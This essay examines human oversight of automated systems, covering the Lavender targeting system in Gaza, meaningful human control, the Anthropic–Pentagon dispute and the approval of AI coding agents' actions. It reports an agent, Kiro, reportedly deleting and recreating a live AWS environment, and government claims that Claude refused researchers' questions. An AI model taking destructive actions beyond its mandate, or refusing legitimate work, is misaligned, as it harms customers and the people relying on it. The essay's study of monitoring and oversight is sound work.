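In the same statement, the IDF says its procedures require an individual assessment of the military advantage and expected civilian harm for each target, and it denies approving strikes by general category. It says it does not strike when the expected harm would be excessive, which commanders judge on what they know beforehand and not on the outcome. It says it chooses munitions to suit the target and its surroundings, and that most of those it uses are guided. It describes unguided bombs as standard in developed militaries and says its aircraft calculate the release point to drop them precisely. It also says it investigates exceptional incidents. It accuses Hamas of using civilians as human shields by placing fighters and equipment among them, and it "outright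 rejects" the claim that it has any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.

Much of this statement describes what the IDF's directives require, whereas the officers described what they did. Both accounts could be true if officers ignored the directives, but the officers say the army itself approved the shortcut, which directly contradicts the IDF.

### What is documented

| Claim | Evidence |
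|---|---|
| The military had software that rated people by their likeness to known militants | A recorded lecture from 2023 with slides, as well as the officers |
| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people | Four unnamed officers; the IDF denies that a kill list exists |
| About one in ten was a mistake | Unnamed officers, describing an internal check |
| Officers checked only the target's sex | Unnamed officers; the IDF says analysts must examine every target |
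| The check took about 20 seconds | B. |
| The army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant | Two unnamed officers; the IDF says it assesses each strike individually |
| Many families died together | UN figures for the first month, which do not show how the army chose the targets |

In the lecture, the head of a military AI centre described a machine that finds "dangerous people" by comparing them with known militants. He said the army had used it in May 2021 to identify commanders of Hamas missile squads. This is hard to reconcile with the IDF's claim that it uses no such AI, unless the army had stopped using the machine or means something narrow by "identify". He also insisted that people make the final decisions, which fits the IDF's account better.

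Outside analysts have confirmed some of the background but not the reported 20 seconds per name. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used by the Israeli military in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an analysis on the international law blog Opinio Juris, notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that nobody can settle how far the claims are true without full access to the IDF's systems. Records of how long officers spent on each name, and how many names they rejected, would answer most of the question.

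### Can the approving officer answer for a mistake?

Suppose the officers' account is accurate, and B. approved targeting a man who was using his brother's old phone. B. knew how the system tended to fail, but he had not seen the evidence about this man. He could reject a woman, but the officers said the army essentially asked them to treat Lavender's judgment that someone was a militant as an order. He had little time, and little independence from superiors who "really shouted" for more targets. It would be unfair to blame him for missing this particular mistake, because his check could not have revealed it.

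B. is not blameless, though. He knew that about one in ten of the names was wrong, that his check would not catch the errors, and that families would die too. A loan clerk who doesn't know that her approval is useless has an excuse that B. lacks. Soldiers are also supposed to refuse clearly unlawful orders, although a junior officer may find it hard to tell whether a whole procedure is unlawful.

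B. said that everyone around him had lost people on 7 October, and that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is a serious point, since a grieving officer with full discretion might approve worse strikes. But the software was only as impartial as the people who set its threshold and decided how many civilians each strike was allowed to kill, and they had lived through the same attack.

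If the account is right, the commanders who authorised general use of Lavender are more to blame. They had the results of the sample, the power to require a better check, and days rather than seconds to decide.

### Sparrow's argument about autonomous weapons

In 2007, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that it would be wrong to use weapons that select and attack targets without anyone's approval, because nobody could justly be held responsible for the deaths they caused. Lavender was not such a weapon, since it did not drop bombs by itself.

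Sparrow holds that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can answer for each death, which he regards as a minimum of respect for the enemy. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, and considers who might be responsible. The programmers may have warned of the risk, and the aircraft has since learned from experience, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commander sent the aircraft but did not choose the target, and the more autonomous the aircraft is, the less fair it is to blame her. Blaming the aircraft is pointless because nobody can meaningfully punish it. Since nobody can fairly be held responsible, Sparrow concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

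The usual reply is that commanders can be held responsible for deploying the weapon. Someone who lets a dangerous dog loose in a crowded park is responsible for the bites, even if she could not predict whom it would attack. The legal scholar Roorda applies similar reasoning to NATO's targeting procedures (described in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, 2018). Commanders who follow those procedures will use an autonomous weapon only where it can act as they intend. If they use it anywhere else, they are culpable for that decision.

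The reply is convincing when the risk is known. A commander who approves a system with a 10 percent error rate can't say which people it will wrongly mark as targets, but she knows roughly how many, and she has chosen to accept their deaths. Sparrow's argument is stronger when a carefully tested weapon fails in a way no one could have foreseen. Even then, the lack of anyone to blame may not make the weapon uniquely wrong, because ordinary missiles also malfunction without anyone being at fault.

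Whether an approving officer fills the responsibility gap depends on how the officer reviews each target. An analyst who examined each target independently, as the IDF says its analysts must, could catch mistakes and fairly be held responsible for those she carelessly missed. An officer who only confirms that the target is male adds little responsibility, since the commanders were already responsible for the policy. His approval mostly hides their role, because an inquiry into a single death would find that he approved the target, while the threshold, the error rate and the 20-second review all resulted from decisions made before he saw the name.

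### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" became popular in debates about autonomous weapons because it requires more than having a person press a button. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven observed that policymakers and engineers had no detailed theory of what it meant, and proposed one with two necessary conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

Both come from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's philosophical theory of "guidance control". A person controls an action in this sense if it results from a way of deciding that is her own and that responds to reasons. Someone whose severe phobia keeps her in the house even when she recognises an excellent reason to leave lacks this control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea from a single mind to a system of people and machines.

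**Tracking** requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The test is what the system would do if the facts were different. It would have to register whether children were at the target, and change its behaviour if its users had reason to call off the attack. An image classifier that seems to tell wolves from huskies fails this kind of test if it actually detects snow, which appears in most of the wolf pictures, because it would call a husky in snow a wolf.

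**Tracing** requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and how its use may affect the world. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold her responsible for those effects. Her responsibility can come from an earlier decision. For example, a drunk driver who can no longer drive safely is responsible because he chose to start drinking.

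The approving officer in Abraham's account does badly on tracking. If a Hamas member's brother had the phone, the officer would still hear a man's voice and approve the target. If a woman had the phone, he would reject the target. Like the classifier that detects snow, the officer responds to something that often accompanies the relevant fact rather than to the fact itself.

But the result depends on whose reasons the system is supposed to track. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control even when it serves bad aims. Their example is a commander who knows that a weapon can't comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway. If Israeli commanders wanted to attack as many probable militants as possible and accepted that one in ten would be a mistake, Lavender may have tracked their reasons quite well. On this theory, the system the officers described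 could have been under the meaningful control of commanders but not of the officers who approved its targets.

Tracing is harder to judge because whoever ordered the sample knew the error rate, but there is no evidence of whether they felt responsible for the resulting deaths. One officer added about 1,200 people to the home-tracking system on his own initiative because attacks had fallen. "In retrospect, it seems like a serious decision I made," he told Abraham. He had the power to make it but apparently did not appreciate its importance at the time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite research suggesting that dependence on computers can weaken people's sense of responsibility. The drone overseers with one option similarly felt less responsible for a crash.

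They also think that operators must check in advance whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers must make this check possible. This seems right, and it would count against B., who knew what his job involved. It counts even more against whoever designed a procedure in which officers were not expected to see the evidence.

### Human judgment or approval for each strike?

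The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires American weapons with autonomous functions to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human to approve each strike, but senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before deployment. US officials have described "appropriate" as a flexible term. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to use a weapon that then selects individual targets.

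Other writers, including the philosopher Peter Asaro, want a human to decide on each attack shortly before it begins. Someone would then have to consider the target as things stand at that moment, and an army couldn't attack faster than its officers can decide. But this is impractical for a ship that has to shoot down a dozen incoming missiles in seconds. The American standard fits that case better, though it lets the department that wants the weapon decide how much judgment is appropriate.

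Requiring approval for each strike also guarantees very little about the quality of that approval. According to the officers, someone approved every name from Lavender, so the procedure would satisfy a rule that required only human approval. A useful rule would specify what evidence the officer must see, how long she has to decide, and whether she can refuse without punishment.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014. In 2023 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons asked an expert group to draft elements of an agreement and report to a review conference in 2026. Drafts have referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the American term, "judgement", with its main rival, "control". In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold further consultations in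 New York, and the Secretary-General has called for a binding treaty by 2026. The Geneva group works by consensus, so a single military power can block an agreement. The talks also concentrate on weapons that attack without human intervention, so any resulting treaty may not cover software that only proposes targets to an officer.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the American government went to court after a dispute over limits on military AI. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company wanted assurances that the military would not use its technology for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, but the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes.

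On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms, and it refused, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 3 March he formally declared the use of Claude in the department's systems a supply chain risk. The department then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

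The government argued that Claude might be unreliable when it was needed. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a summary by the law firm Steptoe, reports that the government presented evidence that the model had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a potential operation as a breach of its terms. The department feared that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during active operations. Anthropic argued that the designation was arbitrary, exceeded the department's authority and violated the constitution. Varona's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its request for a rehearing, warned that American companies risked punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

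The courts have split, partly because the government relied on two different laws. In August a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic on one of them, finding that the government had retaliated against the company for speaking out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. It held that this law did not require malicious intent, and that the government had acted because contract negotiations failed, not because of Anthropic's public statements.

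On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later, and Morse thought the court would probably grant it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). In September, the Pentagon was already preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

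There is a good case that elected governments, not their suppliers, should decide how armed forces fight, and a commander needs to know that her tools will work. But a supplier can reasonably decline to sell its product for a use it considers dangerous, and the buyer can go elsewhere. It is harder to say whether the government may also stop contractors from using that supplier in their military work. Neither court had to decide whether a human should approve each strike.

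OpenAI has published similar limits. It says its Pentagon contracts bar the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons or make "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If so, the Pentagon is willing to accept some restrictions, though they may differ in detail from those Anthropic wanted. A ban on fully autonomous weapons would probably not cover a tool like Lavender, because an officer approves the targets. Lavender might fall under a ban on automated decisions, but only if an officer's 20 seconds of checking does not count as a human decision.

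### What perfect human control would not fix

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven list three common objections to autonomous weapons: that machines can't distinguish civilians from fighters as the law requires, that it is wrong in principle to let a machine decide who dies, and that nobody will be responsible for mistakes. An officer with complete control would largely answer all three objections. She would have the whole file, as much time as she wanted and full freedom to refuse, and she would never misidentify anyone.

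An officer who correctly identifies a target may still approve an unlawful strike. The law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. An officer who spoke to Abraham gave the example of one Hamas member at home with ten civilians, usually women and children. Suppose the army makes 100 such strikes, each killing ten bystanders, and ten of the strikes also kill a civilian mistaken for a militant. The strikes kill 1,010 civilians in total. Preventing all ten mistakes would save 110 of them, or about 11 percent. The other 900 would still die unless the army refused to kill ten civilians to reach one junior militant.

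The number of strikes is a separate problem, because each could pass a legal test by itself while together they destroyed much of a city. Before Lavender, investigating each target took so much work that the list was limited to a few dozen senior people. Once software could supply tens of thousands of names, an officer who turned one down moved on to the next. "Because of the system, the targets never end," another officer said. Careful review would slow the strikes, but an army could offset the delay by hiring more reviewers, and no single officer decides when the total is too high.

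Greater control may also make the job harder to bear by exposing officers to moral injury, the lasting psychological harm that comes from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates one's own moral beliefs. The psychiatrist Jonathan Shay developed the idea while working with American veterans of the Vietnam War. An officer who has read about the children in a house and approves the strike anyway has more to live with than one who only heard a man's voice for a few seconds. B. said of Lavender that "the machine did it coldly" and that this made it easier for him.

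An officer's distress can be a sign that something is wrong with a strike, so a procedure that removes the distress also removes a reason to stop. Some people would still count sparing soldiers this distress as a benefit of automation. An army could reduce the harm by letting officers refuse particular strikes without punishment, but it would have to accept fewer strikes, because some officers would refuse.

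## Engineers who approve the actions of AI agents

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions instead of only answering a question. If an engineer asks a coding agent to diagnose and fix a slow web page, the agent reads files, runs commands, rewrites code and tests the result. An engineer who supervises an agent may have to approve dozens of quite different actions in an afternoon, whereas the officers who approved Lavender's targets made the same kind of decision repeatedly.

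An engineer usually approves an AI agent's work at two points, before the agent acts and after the code is finished. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the company's coding agent originally asked for approval by default before it ran a command or modified a file. When the code is finished, the agent submits a pull request, a proposed change to the shared code, and an engineer reviews it before it becomes part of the product. The engineer is in the loop at both points, but if she lets the agent act without asking, she is at most on the loop.

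### The Amazon disruption of December 2025

In mid-December 2025, customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, lost access in one region to a tool that tracks their spending. In February 2026 the *Financial Times* linked the disruption to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. According to GeekWire, the newspaper relied on four people familiar with the matter, who said the interruption lasted 13 hours and happened after engineers allowed Kiro to make changes and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee said that engineers had let the agent work without human intervention, and called this outage and an earlier one "small but entirely foreseeable".

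Amazon published a rebuttal on 20 February. It blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It said the disruption had affected a single service in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. Amazon called the claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false", and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the other incident had happened elsewhere in the company.

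The two accounts conflict less than Amazon's tone suggests. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. Jacobs's *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages* reports that Amazon also told reporters the engineer had broader permissions than expected. If the newspaper's sources are right, the disruption had two causes, the permissions that made the deletion possible and the agent's decision to delete. An engineer with the same permissions could have done the same damage by hand, but most engineers would hesitate before deleting a system that customers were using. Amazon is right, though, that tighter permissions would have prevented the disruption whatever the agent chose.

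It is hard to say how much the engineers were to blame. They apparently gave up the chance to approve each step, and if they knew that Kiro could delete a live system, that was careless. But if the permissions were broader than the engineer expected, she did not know the one fact that made the agent dangerous. Amazon did not explain who had set the permissions. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at another company, told TechTarget that engineers should generally not be able to run commands on live systems at all, and that nobody should have so much access without a colleague's review. Amazon has since made such a review mandatory. Like Uber's changes after the Tempe crash, this suggests that the company could have taken a practical precaution earlier.

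Amazon designed Kiro, deployed it and employed the engineers, so its customers had no reason to care which part of the company was at fault. The label "user error" still matters commercially, because Amazon sells such agents and would rather have the failure blamed on a careless employee than on an unreliable product. This is close to Elish's moral crumple zone, although the public never learned who the engineer was.

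### The disputed sign-off rule

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping website had several outages, including one that stopped customers from checking out for about six hours. The *Financial Times* then reported a new safeguard. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) summarises an email in which Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, reportedly planned to require junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes.

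Amazon says that it introduced no such requirement, that only one of the outages involved an AI tool, and that none involved code written by AI. Internal documents suggest greater concern. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site, and that an early draft of one document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents. That reference was deleted before the meeting. Amazon evidently discussed stricter checks, but there is no good evidence that the sign-off rule ever took effect.

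Such a rule would have been clearly attractive because a senior engineer is more likely to know what a change might break. But it would also have given all the extra work to a small group. Suppose six junior engineers each submit five AI-assisted changes a day to the same senior colleague. If each approval takes 15 minutes, she would spend seven and a half hours a day on them. Amazon had announced about 30,000 corporate job cuts since October.

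A sign-off on code would probably not have prevented the outage that Amazon did connect with AI, in which an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. The engineer decided what to do and did it, which is as much control as most rules about human oversight require, but still didn't catch the error.

### What an approval rate shows

Users of Claude Code accept 97 percent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic infers that many of them click by reflex, which may well be true, but the rate doesn't prove it. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, an engineer who reads every command and refuses only the dangerous ones will accept 99.9 percent, while one who approves everything without reading it will accept 100 percent. Real users accept fewer than either, presumably because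 they also refuse harmless commands when they want the agent to try something else.

To test whether people pay attention, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in the session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated check called auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

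Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing manual approval with auto mode as the default for most users, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were also working on somebody else's project in a test environment, and an engineer might look harder at a command that could wipe her own company's database. But the decline over a session is what Bainbridge's argument about monitoring would predict. A tester who has accepted 50 safe commands in a row has learned that reading them is usually a waste of time.

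Anthropic also has data from real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because an AI model graded the sessions and people who choose auto mode may use the agent for different work.

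The same users are much less compliant when Claude Code presents a plan for the whole task, rejecting 39 percent of plans. This figure doesn't measure how well people catch dangers either, since users may reject a plan only because they prefer a different design. But it suggests that engineers use their judgment when asked a question they can answer, such as whether this is the right way to fix the problem, and stop using it by the two hundredth question about a single command.

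An engineer who accepts a dangerous command without reading it usually has the power to refuse, and often has the knowledge to recognise the danger. She can take as long as she likes over any one request, but reviewing 200 a day at 30 seconds each takes an hour and 40 minutes. Whoever sets up the agent to ask that often is relying on attention that people don't have, and deserves much of the blame when that attention fails. The engineer has less excuse when the request concerns a major change to a live system, because such requests should be rare and Anthropic still advises people to review them personally.

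Asking engineers for approval less often can make each approval more valuable. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that AWS's Kiro team uses to investigate alarms. Almost 97 percent of its actions only read information, so engineers can let those go ahead and restrict the rest. When an alarm went off at 2:33 one Sunday morning, the agent wrote a diagnosis with supporting evidence in less than 14 minutes, and the engineer on call read it and decided what to do.

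Reviewing an agent's report of its investigation is a better job than approving 200 commands, according to the team that built the agent. But the engineer still depends on what the agent included in the report. If it wrongly ruled out the real cause, she might have to repeat the investigation to discover the mistake, which makes it harder to blame her for missing it.

### Twice as much code for the same reviewers

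The second kind of approval, code review, depends on how much code there is to review. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a medium-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests each engineer completed per month. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI.

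Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer adopted AI and continued to rise with use. The company roughly reached its target after ten months. By then it attributed about 90 percent of pull requests to AI, and each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Within months of the announcement, automated reviewers were covering more pull requests than human reviewers, who increasingly approved changes without commenting.

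An example with invented numbers shows why this could be dangerous. A reviewer has five hours a week for reviews and works 50 weeks a year. One change in 20 contains a serious fault, and she finds a smaller share of these faults when she has less time for each change.

| | Before | After output doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per week | 10 | 20 |
| Minutes per change | 30 | 15 |
| Faulty changes per year | 25 | 50 |
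| Share of faults she finds | 80% | 60% |
| Faults she misses per year | 5 | 20 |

Output has doubled, but the reviewer misses four times as many faults. Spending half an hour on each of the 20 changes would take ten hours a week, five more than she spends now, and the extra time would have to come out of her own work. She could instead keep to five hours by spending five minutes on each of the 15 routine changes and 45 minutes on each of the five riskiest, which may be the most sensible choice. A reviewer who approves most changes in five minutes without comment therefore isn't necessarily careless, provided she can tell which changes are risky.

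In this example, the proportion of changes with a missed fault rises from 1 to 2 percent. He and his colleagues found no such increase. The share of changes that engineers later had to undo stayed flat, as did the fixes that followed a change. Perhaps the automated reviewers made up for the lost human attention, or the human comments had never prevented many faults. It is too early to call this a success, because engineers undo only the mistakes they notice. Even at a flat rate, doubling the number of changes means more mistakes in total. The company was also an unusually favourable place for AI, with no limits on how much its engineers could use the tools.

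Studies of public software projects also have difficulty measuring attention. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) found that reviewers closed rejected pull requests from most agents faster than those from people, and that it was unclear whether anyone had examined them properly. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests generally attracted more comments than people's. But review software wrote about half of all comments at the company He and colleagues studied, so a long discussion may contain little human thought.

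In a survey of 1,100 developers reported by TechTarget, 96 percent did not trust AI-generated code to work correctly, yet only 48 percent always checked it before adding it to their project. The company behind the survey sells tools that check code, so it benefits from alarming results, but the survey still suggests that most developers know they should check. They therefore can't claim ignorance as an excuse. An engineer who skips the check to go home early is to blame for it. If she skips it because her manager has doubled her reviews without giving her more time, she has a much better excuse, and the manager bears more of the blame.

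### A named owner for every agent

Organisations could respond to these problems by giving every agent a named human owner who answers for what it does. The best reason to do so is that an agent's behaviour has many sources. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) explains that the developer gives an agent hidden instructions, the user adds a request, and the agent reacts to tools, websites and other agents. The developer can't foresee every request and the user can't foresee how the agent will carry it out, so each can blame the other when something goes wrong. If the owner's name is recorded from the start, at least one person can't shift the blame.

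When an agent has an owner, certain duties are also harder to forget, such as removing permissions the agent no longer needs and switching it off when the project ends or the engineer who set it up changes jobs. People whom the agent harms know whom to ask for an explanation, which would have helped Frances Walter's family when her insurer stopped paying. An owner who expects such questions has a reason to be careful.

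The objection is that making an engineer the named owner of an agent doesn't give her control over it. *One engineer, 50 agents* (Doerrfeld, 2026) profiles AWS's Kiro team. If an engineer supervised 50 agents through an eight-hour day, she would have less than ten minutes for each, and an agent can do a great deal while she isn't watching it. She may not have chosen the agents' permissions or be allowed to change them. In the December disruption, Amazon would have known whom to contact if there had been a named owner, but that would not have stopped Kiro from deleting anything.

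Owning an AI agent can create role responsibility without creating moral responsibility for every outcome. An owner who accepts the duty to limit an agent's permissions deserves blame if she never checks them, but not for a failure that careful work would not have prevented. The duty is real only if she has the authority to restrict and stop the agent, and few enough agents to do this properly. An organisation can test her authority by asking what would happen if she wanted to switch off an agent that her manager wanted to keep. If the agent would keep running, the manager is the owner, even if the register lists her as the owner.

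Krook would go further and make users liable without fault when an agent commits a crime through a commonly known risk. He would also hold developers liable for some harms. Making users liable in this way seems fair when someone runs an agent for her own profit, since she takes the benefit and can decide not to use it. It would be harsh on an employee, because her company decides how many agents to run, keeps the profit, and can insure itself against the damage far more easily than she can.

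### Setting the rules before the agent acts

Baum, Kiener, Langer and Laux argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) that if nobody can watch 50 agents, the owner's most useful work may come before the agents start. They think that under ordinary oversight, an overseer who approves every action loses the benefit of having an agent, while one who looks only at overall patterns may see harm only after it has happened.

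One example is an agent that handles a research-group leader's correspondence. It answers dozens of messages an hour, arranges meetings and declines unimportant requests. It might tell a journalist that the group is busy with a paper, a student what the paper is about, and a conference organiser when the results will be ready. Each reply is polite and harmless on its own, and the leader might well have approved all three. But anyone who compared them would learn something the group wanted to keep confidential.

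Baum and colleagues propose that the engineer write a "normative agenda" in advance, a structured set of rules, constraints and values for the agent, along with the conditions under which it must stop and ask her. The agent then works by itself within those limits, and she makes only the decisions she has reserved for herself. Afterwards she examines what it did and the reasons it recorded, and improves the agenda for the next round.

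The proposal builds on the tracking condition for meaningful human control. Some of the reasons a system should track are "proximal", or close to a single action, such as a driver's reason to brake for a pedestrian. Others are "distal", such as her wish to get home safely rather than quickly. A self-driving car can brake and merge well and still fail to serve that wider aim. The reported deletion at Amazon looks like a failure of this kind. Deleting and rebuilding an environment can be a good way to fix it, but customers needed the service in the meantime.

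A human employee learns such wider aims from training and from colleagues, and her manager can ask whether she understands why they matter. Baum and colleagues argue that an overseer can't rely on this with an agent, so she has to put the aims in writing. The proposal's main weakness is that the aims people absorb from colleagues are often so obvious that nobody thinks to write them down. Few managers, for example, have told an engineer not to delete a service while customers are using it. A broad rule, such as "ask before doing anything that can't be undone", would cover many cases that nobody foresaw. But if the rule is too broad, the engineer will again have to approve 200 requests a day.

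Some indirect evidence supports putting the effort into planning. Claude Code's users objected to plans 13 times as often as to individual commands, and the AWS manager whom Doerrfeld profiles thinks that agents shift engineers' attention towards planning and design. Neither point shows that engineers can write good rules for an agent, and nobody seems to have tested this with anything like Anthropic's planted commands.

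The proposal is more useful for working out who was at fault. Baum and colleagues distinguish failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection. In the Amazon case, if nobody had told Kiro to leave live systems alone, that would be a failure of specification by whoever set the task. If somebody had, but the rule reached Kiro in a form that didn't cover this system, the people who configured Kiro would have to explain why. If Kiro had the right rule and broke it, suspicion would fall on its designers. And if Kiro had tried to delete live systems before and nobody had read the logs, the fault would lie with the people responsible for inspecting them.

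Under this arrangement the overseer has "strict moral answerability". She owes the people affected an explanation even if she did nothing wrong, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. This is a lighter burden than blame, and an engineer who doesn't meet one of the four conditions can still reasonably be required to explain what the agent was allowed to do and why. Many people who suffer harm want such an explanation at least as much as they want someone punished.

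Hindsight could still turn answerability into blame, as it can when a radiologist misses a bleed. After any accident, it is easy to think of a rule that would have prevented it. The engineer should be judged on whether a competent peer would have written that rule with what she knew beforehand. Someone who had no say over the agenda had no opportunity to take precautions, so by Baum and colleagues' own reasoning she shouldn't have to answer for the agent at all.

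### Can an engineer take responsibility voluntarily?

Maximilian Kiener, one of Baum's co-authors, has argued elsewhere that a person can make herself answerable simply by saying so, much as I can consent to a neighbour using my garden by telling him he may. Kiener thinks that someone who says "I will answer for what this system does", whether before or after it causes harm, owes an explanation to anyone it harms, even if she would otherwise have owed them nothing. If he is right, people could close at least part of a responsibility gap by choice.

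Kiener distinguishes his proposal from an earlier one by Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens, who suggested that a military commander could accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Kiener's version is easier to defend because a person can promise to explain, apologise and help to put things right, and then keep that promise. Volunteering to take the blame doesn't make her guilty, just as offering to serve a thief's sentence doesn't make an innocent person a thief.

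But consent counts only if it is free, and an employee who agrees to answer for an agent may have had little choice. He and colleagues note that using AI effectively became "a fundamental expectation" of every Shopify employee, and that Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools. AWS reportedly wanted 80 percent of its developers to use AI for coding every week, while Amazon was cutting thousands of jobs. An engineer at such a company whose manager asks her to become the owner of 12 agents may agree mainly because she is afraid to refuse.

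A commitment made under pressure can still be binding. Surgeons and pilots also take on responsibility because they need to earn a living, and people still hold them to it. But a pilot chose the profession knowing what it involved, trained for years, and can refuse to fly a plane she considers unsafe. The engineer may have taken a job writing software and learned later that she would have to answer for a machine's work. Her acceptance deserves more weight if she understood what the agents could do, could turn down an agent she thought was unsafe without risking her job, and could give up the role if the company took away the time or authority it required. Without those options, she has no real choice, and her agreement only changes who gets the blame.

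Kiener's idea fits senior managers better. The chief technology officer who told his engineers to double their output could also have promised to answer for whatever the overloaded reviewers missed. He set the target, and he was better placed than they were to change it or get them more help.

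## Laws that require a human overseer and laws that release one

Legislators can assign responsibility by law even if no engineer or manager volunteers for it, and many have done so by requiring a person to oversee automated decisions. By contrast, a British law passed in 2024 lets the person in the driver's seat of a self-driving car stop watching the road, and makes a company responsible for how the car drives.

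### What 41 policies ask of the overseer

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collected 41 documents on how people should oversee algorithms in government, including laws, bills, official guidance and court rulings. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by software. Fourteen stress that officials keep the discretion to overrule the algorithm. The other seven call for "meaningful" human input. None defines "meaningful", but they suggest that a reviewer must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information instead of relying on its output. These requirements are close to the conditions of power, knowledge and independence, but they leave out the condition of time.

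The restrictions on "solely" automated decisions are the easiest to evade, because an agency can add an official who approves everything. They also don't cover many of the most disputed tools, since judges and social workers already make the final decision when these tools are used.

Green argues that real discretion doesn't solve the problem either, because people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. Police in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged the matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrule tools that estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial, mostly to detain people the tool recommended releasing. They also tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. A judge who detains someone against the tool's recommendation may have information the tool lacks,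 so the overrides alone are weak evidence of bad judgment, but the harsher treatment of Black defendants with the same score is harder to defend.

The usual remedies have been disappointing. Explaining an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong, and automation bias persists after training.

### Does oversight make bad tools look safe?

Green's more serious charge is that oversight rules make flawed algorithms look acceptable and shift the blame to front-line staff. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the first known American case of its kind. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time, which means officers would have to reject 24 of every 25 matches.

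The match was clearly wrong, so it was fair to blame the officers for relying on it. But the chief had chosen a tool he knew was nearly always wrong, and a detective's care would not change that.

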